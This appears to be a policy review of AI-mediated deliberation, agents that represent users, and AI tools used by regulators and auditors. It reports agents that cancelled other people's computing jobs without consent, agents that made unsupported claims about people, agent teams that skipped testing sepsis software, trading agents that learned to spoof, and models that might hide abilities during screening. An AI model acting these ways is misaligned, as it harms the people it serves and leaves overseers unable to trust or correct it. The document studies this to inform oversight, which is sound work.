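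That is a modest win over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. But the machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. It also ran on Chinchilla, which is far weaker than today's models.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group of five that split three to two scores 20 points, and one that split four to one scores 60. Using the machine raised agreement by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. When other participants only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't change.

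The convergence may be due more to private mediation than to AI. Views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. Participants also reported no change in their view in 60% of rounds.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts, but this one didn't, so the participants relied on what they already knew.

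### Did the minority get a fair hearing?

The paper's summary says that the machine "prominently incorporated dissenting voices" into its statements, whereas Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, stresses that opinions were more likely to shift towards the majority. Both are right, because the first describes the text of the statements and the second describes the participants' views, which the researchers measured separately.

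To estimate how much weight each side's opinions had in the statements, the researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after critiques, so the critiques gave the minority somewhat more influence on the wording than its share of the group.

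But when people changed their minds, they tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Outside raters saw no significant difference in how well the machine's and the human mediators' statements included the minority view.

This shift is harmless if the majority had better arguments, since deliberation is partly meant to change people's minds, but worrying if people gave way because the statement made them feel outnumbered. Two findings count against the second explanation. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements didn't move further towards the majority, and participants said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

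All of these figures are averages, so, as Chooi and colleagues point out, they don't guarantee a minority any influence in a particular discussion. Even with an average weight of 0.36, the minority may have had almost no effect on the text in some groups. This matters little for a discussion of the voting age, but a small country or a persecuted group would reasonably want a guarantee before taking part.

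Sharoff also wrongly describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample. Only the 200 people in the assembly were representative. The researchers recruited most of the others through an online platform, without trying to match the population.

### Is agreement the right goal?

The designers trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, and several critics object that this isn't deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises their arguments. One critic, Volpe, argues that Habermas himself did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández) examines the values built into the machine's design, including the assumption that the purpose of deliberation is agreement.

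A group bitterly divided over whether to pause AI development might unanimously endorse the statement "AI companies should act responsibly". The machine would score well even though the group still disagreed about a pause.

The evidence suggests the machine did better than this. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', and participants preferred revisions that used their critiques over ones that ignored them. But the critics are right that endorsement doesn't show whether anyone understands the other side better. Participants said they had learned about other views, but they never had to answer a question from someone who disagreed. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation, which this design mostly removes.

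In Tessler and colleagues' 2026 essay, the designers reply that common ground needn't mean full agreement. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give a later negotiation its agenda. This is a good answer, but the 2024 experiments mainly tested how well people liked the statements, not whether a list of disagreements helped anyone negotiate.

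Pol.is is an online platform designed to show where people disagree. People submit short statements and vote on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike, then shows where the groups agree and where they split. Nobody has to endorse a common text. But votes on one-line statements don't record people's reasons, and somebody still has to write the policy. For parties that distrust each other, Pol.is may be a better first step than a draft agreement, because it can show them that they disagree on far fewer points than they thought.

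AI can also improve a conversation without aiming for agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express their views, though neither side's policy positions changed.

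Zaghouani proposes keeping the AI but making its statements easier to challenge. Software would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, and check each link by removing a contribution and seeing whether the clause changed. Participants could challenge about three clauses per round, and no statement would be final until people approved it. Nobody has yet tested whether this works, but it would answer much of the objection because people could find out if their points had been dropped and complain.

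Whether the objection matters also depends on how the statement is used. If people go on to debate and vote on it, starting with a draft that most of them like does little harm. But a government that treated the draft as the public's decision would be skipping the debate.

### From five people to a thousand

The political scientist James Fishkin argued that democracies have trouble achieving three things at once: broad participation, careful deliberation and an equal say. An election provides participation and equality but little deliberation. A citizens' assembly provides deliberation and equality, but only for a few hundred people. An open online forum can provide participation and deliberation, but organised groups may dominate it, as they did in some of the consultations described earlier.

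Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 essay that AI could ease this trade-off because, unlike a human mediator, a model can read a thousand opinions. They are mostly Google DeepMind researchers assessing their own machine, but they are fairly frank about the difficulties. A statement that has to please a thousand people may be short and bland. It is also hard to check, since a person would have to read all thousand opinions to be sure the machine hadn't invented one.

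One proposal works in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and an AI system would write a statement of each table's common ground. It would then merge the 100 statements into ten, one for each cluster of tables, and merge those ten into one. Residents could read the statement at each stage and see where their view had dropped out.

However, staged voting has an old weakness, which is that a minority can determine the result. If each stage simply followed its majority, 216 people out of 1,000 would be enough, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Assigning people to tables at random would make this very unlikely, and compromise wording would soften the result, but an organiser who chose the tables could badly distort it.

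Scale also depends on whether people want to take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in running a discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly described three of the tasks as done by AI and three as done by people.

Respondents were less willing to join a discussion when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be worse. Willingness was 0.30 points lower, a small effect given that the average answer was about 4 and the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers varied, was nearly 2. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarised opinions or organised arguments, which is most of what the Habermas Machine does. They minded AI fact-checkers much less.

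These people were imagining a discussion, while the British participants had used the machine and mostly liked it. Both reactions could be genuine, but people have to decide whether to take part before they have tried it. Respondents who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no reluctance, so an AI-run consultation might attract too many AI enthusiasts. That bias would be especially awkward if the consultation were about how to regulate AI.

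### Sending an AI to deliberate for you

The Habermas Machine saves the mediator time, but participants still have to write, read and rank. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that is meant to save participants time too, by having an AI agent deliberate for each person.

The agent interviews its user and writes down what it learns. It then joins discussions on its own whenever it judges that it knows enough about the user's views. It writes an opinion, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the agents' statements. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, which can change whenever an agent joins or a user edits something. A weekly email shows users one of their agent's recent actions and invites them to correct it.

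| Method | What a person does | What comes out | How a person can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Discusses the issue with others | A report or recommendations | Argue during the meetings |
| Pol.is | Votes on short statements | A map of opinion groups | Vote again or add a statement |
| Habermas Machine | Writes an opinion and ranks drafts | One statement | Critique the draft |
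| Habermolt | Answers an agent's questions | One statement, which can change | Edit what the agent wrote or remembers |

By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. The results were not encouraging about how well agents represent their users. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents that knew more about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions.

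This probably happened because the agents' answers partly reflected the underlying model's views instead of their users'. The evidence is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people who complete an interview may hold more unusual views. If this explanation is right, a consultation with a million AI representatives could appear to have enormous participation while mostly measuring the default outputs of a few models.

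Users rarely caught such mistakes. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site revised an opinion. A correction could improve the agent's future contributions but didn't change its old ones in other discussions. An active agent could therefore misrepresent its user in dozens of places before the user noticed. There is also the question of which decisions people may lawfully hand to such an agent.

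Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing the final statement, using two AI judges and ten discussions. The site's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents' views, but they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on them. A single AI model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about whether its statements still represented the agents, so the trade-off between specificity and representation is less certain than the averages suggest. It is still plausible, because people may object to a statement that names a deadline or a responsible body.

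### What happens when everyone has their own agent

AI agents that represent different people may also have to divide something up. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent that served a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent. It used 77 scenarios in which people shared a limited computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a deadline for software changes.

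The teams did worse in all four settings, even when the agents could send each other messages. In the computing scenarios, for example, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result for the group, while a team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30%. In the larger teams, many agents never did anything. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run. Those runs usually produced a better total for the group, but that doesn't help the people whose jobs were cancelled.

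In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the team runs. However, a Claude Opus 5 judge identified these claims, and nobody checked its judgements against a human's.

Some of the failures happened because the agent that placed the order often did so before it received the special request, which another agent had nearly always sent. Making agents read their messages first fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers just ran them again. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Separate agents can therefore work well if somebody sets good rules for all of them.

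Like the Habermas Machine, the single agent in these experiments takes input from everyone and serves the whole group. When people trust the same agent, this seems better than having a separate agent represent each of them. Rival companies and governments mostly don't trust the same agent, and nobody has the authority to set rules for all their separate agents.

### When the parties can walk away

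Tessler and colleagues listed contract agreements and diplomatic negotiations among possible uses of the Habermas Machine, but did not test either. In their 2026 essay, they call multilateral negotiation a more speculative use and leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. There are good reasons to doubt that the machine's results would carry over to such negotiations.

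Suppose a British regulator wants to test an American company's new model before its release. The regulator would rather keep the model out of Britain than accept less than three weeks of testing, and the company would rather skip the British market than wait more than five. Both would prefer any period between three and five weeks to no deal, and a mediator could help them find one.

If the company would wait only two weeks, no deal is acceptable to both sides, however it is worded. A machine trained to maximise endorsement might still suggest "sufficient time for testing". Both sides could sign that, but by the time they argued about what it meant, the company might have released the model.

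Both sides also have reasons to hide their limits. The company could accept five weeks but might say it can't wait more than two, and the regulator might insist on six. If a machine treated both claims as true, it would find no possible deal. The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think, which is reasonable to expect of volunteers discussing the voting age but not of negotiators.

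A mediator that speaks to each side privately could help, because the parties might tell it things they wouldn't tell each other. But they would still have a reason to exaggerate, since the mediator's proposal depends on what they say. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations secret, can both walk away, and receive no outside subsidy, no procedure can guarantee every sale that would benefit both. A smarter mediator would face the same limit unless it could learn the valuations some other way.

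Another difficulty is that the Habermas Machine gives five people equal votes, but a majority is not enough when an agreement needs a particular party's cooperation. If Dev in the earlier example ran the only company with test results to publish, he could refuse to publish them whatever the other four voted for. Chooi and colleagues' rule doesn't solve this either, because one person in five can block only a draft that they rank below more than 80% of the drafts. Adding "no deal" to the ballot and discarding any draft that an essential party ranks below it would be a simple improvement, although a party could lie about that ranking too.

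Changing a negotiator's mind may also achieve less than changing a citizen's. A diplomat who finds the other side's statement persuasive must still follow instructions from their government, and a company's lawyer must still represent the company's interests.

Who runs the AI mediator also matters. Google is a frontier developer, so its competitors and regulators would be reluctant to reveal their negotiating limits to a mediator on Google's computers. Governments would have similar worries about a mediator hosted in another country. An independent host might help, but the parties would have to agree on one and on how to check that it kept their secrets.

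These problems are less serious when governments are drafting a non-binding text. In May 2027, the co-chairs of the UN's second Dialogue on AI must help governments agree on "common understandings". An AI model could produce several drafts from the written submissions within minutes, and delegations could rank the drafts themselves instead of having a second model predict their rankings. In their essay, Tessler and colleagues similarly suggest using AI for an early phase and leaving the high-stakes details to existing methods.

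The most popular draft might say very little. The first Dialogue's co-chairs didn't need AI to find four points that hardly any government would reject. AI might be more useful for writing specific drafts, such as one that defines a serious AI incident and sets a deadline for reporting it. Many delegations would object, but the co-chairs would learn which governments objected and to which words.

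## Can AI tools make regulators and auditors better at overseeing AI?

Once governments agree on a rule for AI companies, someone has to check whether the companies follow it. Regulators often have too few staff to read all the material they receive, and AI tools could do some of that reading. How much the tools help depends on the task and on what people do with the results.

### Five jobs an AI tool could do

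Regulators and auditors could probably start most easily by using AI to read filings. A developer's safety framework and test results may be hundreds of pages long, and a language model can quickly list the promises that have changed since last year. France's financial supervisor already has a tool that reads the information documents for life insurance products and ranks the products by complexity, according to a 2026 article by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues for S&P Global, a financial data and ratings company.

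Sorting incident reports becomes more important as their number grows. The SEC, the American securities regulator, receives over 45,000 tips and complaints a year. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by three consultants, suggests that AI could put the most specific and checkable tips first and group those that name the same people.

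Suppose that 1% of those tips are serious, and that a tool flags 90% of the serious tips and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Staff would have 4,860 tips to read instead of 45,000, but only 405 of those would be serious, and another 45 serious tips would go unread. These percentages are invented, but any sorting tool makes both kinds of mistake, and staff notice only the false alarms because they don't read the tips the tool leaves unflagged.

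Drafting letters and reports is less risky, provided that somebody who knows the case reads the draft before it goes out.

Testing AI models produces thousands of answers to grade, and researchers often have another model grade them. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read transcripts of AI agents at work and record whether any agent had noticed a danger. They told it to answer "yes" only if it could quote the words that showed this. An auditor could use the same rule, because a person can check a quotation in seconds.

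Monitoring AI systems already in use is the hardest of the five jobs because it requires a steady supply of data from the company. An AI tool can read records faster, but only those the company has handed over. If a British regulator has no legal power to see a developer's test results, a better tool won't give it access.

### What four British regulators do with generative AI

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the British regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. In June 2026, it published a review of six sessions held over the previous year in which the regulators' staff compared AI tools (DRCF, 2026). All four have given staff general AI tools for everyday work.

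The Competition and Markets Authority has gone furthest, building an AI agent that goes through online shops as a customer would and records each step. The agent looks for practices such as drip pricing, in which a shop advertises a low price and adds compulsory fees at the checkout. The authority says this work helped it open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to a hundred others.

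The Financial Conduct Authority ran a short pilot to find "sludge", meaning design that makes it hard for customers to do things like cancel a subscription. Staff normally look for it by clicking through websites themselves. Language models could pose as different kinds of customer and do many of these audits quickly. But they needed carefully written instructions to give consistent results, they misread some web pages, and people still had to check their findings.

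One of the four regulators (the DRCF doesn't say which) has a tool that searches approved documents and adds relevant passages to each question before the model answers. This reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them. The review also describes Ofcom's audits of online services and the data protection regulator's large-scale checks on cookies, without saying that either uses generative AI.

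Several of the regulators test a tool before they rely on it. They write test questions, choose the source documents and prepare reference answers. They then compare the tool's answers with the reference answers for accuracy, style and substance, and the tool passes if it reaches a set threshold. Staff also try a successful prompt on a different set of documents, in case it works only on the first set.

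Preparing the reference answers takes a long time, and the method works best when it is easy to specify what the tool should do. The question of whether a company tested its model for help with biological weapons has a reference answer, but the question of whether its safety case is convincing may not, because two experts could read the same document and disagree. Much of the judgement in overseeing frontier developers involves questions like the one about the safety case.

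### How far financial supervisors trail the firms they supervise

Researchers have measured AI use by financial supervisors better than AI use by other regulators. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 130 central banks and other financial regulators and 352 financial firms. Fernández and colleagues use a survey of 174 private institutions and a December 2025 study of 148 supervisors, carried out with the SupTech Lab, another Cambridge group. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* covers 35 authorities.

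| Survey | What it counts | Supervisors | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Advanced use of any AI | 20% of 130 | 40% of 352 |
| Fernández and colleagues | Widespread use of generative AI | 2% of 148 | 30% of 174 |
| Central Banking | Any use of AI in supervision | About 74% of 35 | Not asked |

Depending on the question asked, supervisors are therefore either half or a fifteenth as likely as firms to use AI seriously. The 2% figure covers only "sustained deployment with continuous improvement". Another 32% of those supervisors had pilots or limited deployments. Central Banking's figure rose from 24% a year earlier, but the sample is so small that some of the rise could come from a change in which authorities replied.

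In the Cambridge survey, 31% of regulators were using or piloting AI to watch markets for misconduct, 27% to supervise controls on money laundering, and 25% to supervise how firms treat consumers. They used it least for making policy and rules.

Supervisors may not need to catch up with firms in using AI. A bank can try a new tool on its marketing and drop it if it fails, while a supervisor may have to defend its findings in court. Fernández and colleagues accept that supervisors don't need the same technology as the firms they oversee. Their finding that 54% of the supervisors lacked the ability to assess AI tools and models is more worrying. Using AI more wouldn't necessarily fix this, since an official can summarise documents with a chatbot every day without learning how to examine a bank's lending model.

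The Cambridge centre wants regulators to have their own AI agents. It argues that supervisors need systems that can test and respond to risks at machine speed, according to FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*. The argument is persuasive for automated trading, where a problem can spread faster than people can respond. But many authorities don't yet collect the data such an agent would need. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that only 24% gather information on how the industry is adopting AI. Only 5% collect data on whether firms' AI systems are making markets move together, and 57% have no plans to start within two years.

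### Faster work, and thin evidence of better work

These adoption rates don't measure whether oversight has improved. An agency could give every employee an AI tool and find no more wrongdoing than before. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of regulators said they found it hard to measure AI's value to them.

Most of the gains that agencies report are in speed. One central bank told Fernández and colleagues that an AI agent had cut the time for a risk review from a week to less than a day. Italy's securities regulator uses AI to check green bond documents for misleading environmental claims, which now takes ten minutes instead of four hours. Neither figure comes with an error rate, so we can't tell whether the faster checks still catch the problems they are meant to find.

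*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes two government internal control units in Brazil where staff took a 20-hour course and then used mostly free versions of commercial AI tools, with people reviewing the drafts. The average time to process a case fell by 18.2% in one unit and by 50% in the other, which also produced 85% more technical reports.

Gomes designed the course, taught it and managed both units, and he compared each unit only with its own past. The first unit had handled an emergency batch of cases during the comparison year, so that year may not have been typical. The unit's own report mentions no problems caused by AI, but that is no substitute for checking a sample of its decisions for mistakes.

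The evidence for Consult, a British government tool that sorts public responses to consultations into themes, comes closer to measuring accuracy. The tool processed more than 50,000 responses in two hours for £240, according to the trade magazine Public Sector Executive. It agreed with experts 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 55% of the time.

Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy. If the experts saw the tool's answers before giving their own, some of the 83% agreement may reflect deference to the tool. If the 22 hours they spent verifying the results was their total working time, they had less than two seconds per response and can't have read them all.

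The Competition and Markets Authority's eight investigations are the best evidence here that AI helps a regulator find cases. The DRCF doesn't report how many of the agent's alerts were wrong or how many of the eight businesses staff would have found anyway. The investigations also concern shops, whose prices are public. An AI developer's most dangerous model may be running inside the company, where no agent posing as a customer can reach it.

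Less is known about auditors. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed ten of its own AI uses in March 2026, including a tool that sorts text by topic and a generative AI tool for staff, according to New Space Economy. The same month, GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the American tax agency. As its title indicates, the report called for the agency to address problems with skills, information quality and strategic management.

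### When a second check adds almost nothing

Most of these agencies promise that a person will check the AI's work. That check is less useful if the person makes the same mistakes as the tool.

Suppose a regulator's files contain 1,000 real faults. An AI tool misses 10% of them, and a human examiner working alone would miss 20%. If their mistakes are independent, the examiner catches 80 of the 100 faults that the tool missed. Together they miss 20, or 2%:

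0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

This assumes that the examiner reads each file as carefully as if the tool didn't exist. In practice the examiner sees "no problems found" at the top and has forty more files to get through. If the examiner accepts 90% of the tool's misses, together they miss 90 faults, or 9%:

0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

The examiner now catches only ten of the hundred faults the tool misses, leaving 90 undetected. The examiner alone would miss 200, so buying the tool was still a good decision. But people who hear that a human checks everything probably imagine a miss rate closer to 2%.

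Both sums also depend on the examiner never rejecting a correct warning. If the examiner dismisses 5% of the 900 faults that the tool found, the pair misses another 45. The pair then misses 13.5% in total, which is more than the tool misses by itself.

An agency could have examiners reach their own view before they see the tool's answer. Doing this for every file would bring the miss rate back to 2%, but would use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save. Doing it for a random tenth of files would lower the rate only from 9% to 8.3%. The main benefit of this smaller check is that the agency would learn how often its examiners accept the tool's mistakes. Planting files with known faults would also show this, though someone would have to invent convincing faults.

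### The "agentic regulator", a proposal

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a system for finance in which the firm, the regulator and an independent auditor each run their own AI tools, which check one another. They illustrate it with spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders it doesn't intend to complete. In simulations, trading agents rewarded only for profit have learned to spoof without being instructed to.

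The design has four layers:

- Beside each trading model, the firm runs a small module that can restrict or isolate the model within milliseconds.
- At company level, the firm combines data from all its models, in case several of them are spoofing together.
- The regulator's agents look for patterns in anonymised data from many firms, and alert human investigators.
- An independent auditor runs separate checks, a role that an independent verification organisation might fill.

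The checkers would come from several suppliers and include both AI agents and tools that follow fixed rules, so that one flaw or attack couldn't disable them all.

This variety matters because checkers that run on the same underlying model may miss the same faults. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of faults would together miss 0.1%. If all three run on the same model, and each later checker repeats 90% of the misses that reach it, they would together miss 8.1%, so the regulator would gain little by paying for the second and third.

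Kurshan and colleagues proposed this system but didn't build or test it, and their spoofing case combines results from other people's simulations. In one simulation, a detector trained to recognise spoofing eventually forced a trading model to trade honestly. That result is encouraging for the innermost layer but provides little evidence about the other three.

The firm would run the two layers closest to its models, so the regulator would depend on data the firm collected. Kurshan and colleagues suggest tamper-evident records, which can show whether anyone altered an entry later but not whether the firm recorded everything. Regulators could also send compulsory updates to every firm's controls, which would be very useful in an emergency but very damaging if an update contained a mistake.

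Something similar might work for frontier AI. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research in which attackers combined individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone. If the models belonged to different companies, each company would see only its own part of the task, but a regulator with data from both might see the whole. The regulator would need a law requiring companies to share this data, which would include records of what people had asked their chatbots. Misuse could also be harder to identify than spoofing, which leaves a trail of cancelled orders, because a terrorist and a nurse might ask the same question about a virus.

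### Right once or right every time

A regulator also needs a tool that gives similar answers in similar cases. If two companies submit safety plans with the same gap and the tool flags only one, the other has an unfair advantage, and the regulator may never notice.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of consistency in 18 models. It used 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

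The same five models got every group right at least some of the time, so they were capable of the task but inconsistent. Other models did much worse, and one scored only 18.6% on the consistency measure. An agency that picks a cheap, fast model could get much less reliable results.

These scores probably overstate how often models fail on easy work in general. Each group began with a question that at least one leading model had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual tasks, such as counting objects in a picture, while a regulator mostly works with text. This visual weakness could still matter for charts, scanned documents and websites, and it fits with the British pilot in which models misread web pages.

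Even a small error rate adds up over a long checklist. Suppose a tool has a 97% chance of answering each of 30 questions about a filing correctly, and its errors are independent. It will get all 30 right for only about 40% of filings (0.97³⁰).

Regulators could add a consistency check to the tests they already run by asking the tool each question several times and in several wordings. Asking four times takes roughly four times as much computing as asking once, which is still cheap, but writing good variants takes expert time. Repetition also won't catch a mistake that the tool makes every time.

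### More agents, less responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of AI agents that divide up a job can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. Agencies may face this risk if they split a large job among several agents, with one to read the filing, another to compare it with incident reports and a third to write the assessment.

In one task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the patients in the test, so the agents had to choose what to give up. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

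Software built by teams of AI agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than software built by single agents. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 36 points with Opus 4.7. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, often because the fault was in another agent's part. These three differences statistically explained 84% of the gap.

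On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the Mythos Preview team was only three points worse than the single agent, and diffused responsibility explained less of the gap. A regulator therefore can't assume a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

Asking the agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat didn't either. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the job.

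Adding another reviewer therefore looks like weak advice for a regulator's team of AI agents. The better fix also has drawbacks. The lead agent becomes a single point of failure, and a more cautious team raises more false alarms, just as catching more sepsis meant treating more people who didn't have it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, mostly on building software, so nobody knows yet how well the fix works for teams that assess companies.

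### Relying on a model from a company under review

In the Cambridge survey, 65% of regulators built their AI tools on models from outside suppliers, and 48% used OpenAI's. Most of them regulate banks, so they don't oversee OpenAI, but an agency that oversees frontier developers would be overseeing its own supplier if it used OpenAI's models.

This could cause problems even if the developer hasn't rigged its model. Suppose OpenAI uses its own model to help test a new system, and the model misses a kind of flaw. A regulator that checks the results with the same model may miss it too. This is the 9% case from the earlier example, with a second copy of the tool in place of the human. If the supplier can read the regulator's questions, it may also learn what the regulator suspects.

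The regulator would depend on the supplier's prices and on the supplier continuing to offer the model. Governments can also interrupt the supply. During the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models, any foreign regulator that had built its tools on them would have lost those tools for 18 days.

An agency can keep its data private by running models in a secure government cloud or on its own computers. South Korea's central bank runs its own generative AI model on an isolated network, according to Fernández and colleagues. An agency that does this protects confidential data and removes the risk that a supplier will switch the model off, but it has to buy the computers and find people to maintain the system. In the Cambridge survey, 47% of regulators said a lack of talent was holding back their use of AI, and 45% named technology and infrastructure. A secure cloud takes less effort, but the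 agency still relies on somebody else's model.

Using models from two competing developers would reduce the risk of shared blind spots, particularly if the agency never relied solely on a company's own model to check that company. Human reviewers could then concentrate on the files where the two models disagreed. The agency would have to pay for two contracts and two rounds of testing, and retest whenever either supplier changed its model. Rival models may still share some blind spots, so the agency would also need to plant known faults and count how many both models missed.

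Even a tool that the agency owns can direct its attention to the wrong places. FinTech Global's *Regulators' AI tools face the accountability test*, which summarises the argument of a company selling compliance software, warns that a tool trained on old enforcement cases will direct regulators mostly to areas they have investigated before. Few of those cases involve frontier AI, and the next serious incident may not resemble them.

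Someone at the agency therefore has to stay skilled enough to catch what the tools miss. Regulators seem less worried about this than the firms they supervise. In the Cambridge survey, 42% of regulators were concerned about losing human oversight and collective skills, compared with 60% of traditional financial institutions. An agency could keep its examiners in practice by having them work without AI one day a month. That is about 5% of their working time, but the agency would lose less than that because they would still get some work done.

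## Which decisions may be handed to AI, and who answers for them?

An examiner who uses an AI tool to read a company's filings still decides what to do about them. Delegation goes further by giving a person or an AI system the authority to make a decision within set limits. An agency can also delegate by accident, because an official who accepts every recommendation has handed over the decision in practice. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) argues that governments already know a good deal about delegating safely, because legislatures have long handed decisions to expert agencies.

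### Five rules for controlling an expert

A legislature might create an agency to regulate air pollution because its members don't know enough chemistry. The agency then knows more than the people overseeing it, and its staff may start to serve the industry or themselves instead of the public. AI systems could cause both problems. Caputo, a legal scholar, therefore looks to American administrative law, which controls what agencies may do.

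Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, so that the agency can't regulate however it likes. It must also explicitly grant authority over questions of great political or economic importance. Caputo suggests that people should similarly design or closely supervise critical risk thresholds for AI and any military use of autonomous AI.

The agency must then consider the whole record of evidence and give its real reasons, not a justification it thought of later. It must publish most draft rules and answer significant objections from the public. Finally, a court can take a "hard look" at whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its choice, since even a judge who can't assess the chemistry can notice that the agency ignored a major study.

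Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law won't fit every problem in AI governance. For example, agency staff can lose their jobs or reputations if they break the rules, but an AI system can't, so a person has to face the consequences when it breaks them.

### Setting a risk threshold

Caputo's first example is deciding when an AI model needs a comprehensive risk evaluation. He thinks an AI system could do much of the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. He doesn't work through the details, so the numbers here are invented.

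Suppose a regulator gives every new model a quick screening test, scored from 0 to 100. Models that score above a threshold get a full evaluation, which costs $500,000. The regulator has already fully evaluated 200 models and found 20 of them dangerous. It asks an AI system to compare three thresholds using those results.

| Threshold | Models sent for full evaluation | Cost | Dangerous models missed |
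|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | $20 million | 4 of 20 |
| 50 | 70 | $35 million | 1 of 20 |
| 40 | 130 | $65 million | 0 of 20 |

If the law says only "protect the public at reasonable cost", the AI could defend any of the three options, and would in effect be deciding whether catching one more dangerous model is worth $30 million. If the law instead says "miss no more than 5% of dangerous models, at the lowest cost", the AI should propose 50. A good guiding principle has elected politicians make the value judgement and leaves most of the arithmetic to the AI.

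The AI should disclose its data, its assumptions, the thresholds it rejected and how uncertain its results are. For instance, a threshold of 40 caught all 20 dangerous models, but it could still miss future ones. A threshold that misses 14% of dangerous models in the long run has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. The regulator should also disclose who supplied the AI, since a developer whose next model is likely to score 55 would benefit from a threshold of 60.

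Developers could object to the cost, and researchers could object that newer models might hide their abilities during the screening test. Anyone else should be able to comment too. The regulator would have to answer the important objections before deciding.

The head of the regulator would then choose a threshold and give her own reasons for it. She could reject the AI's proposal. A court could check whether she followed the law and dealt with the objections. If she chose 50, and a model that scored 45 later helped someone attack a hospital, she would have to explain that choice to the legislature.

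It is hard to say whether this is one of the critical thresholds Caputo would reserve for people. It only determines which models get a closer look, but a dangerous model that never gets one may go on sale. Another of his examples, deciding how a company should use its limited red-teaming resources, is a better candidate for delegation. The company can reverse the decision a week later, and Caputo would still require explanations and human approval for very large shifts.

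### When officials blamed the chatbot

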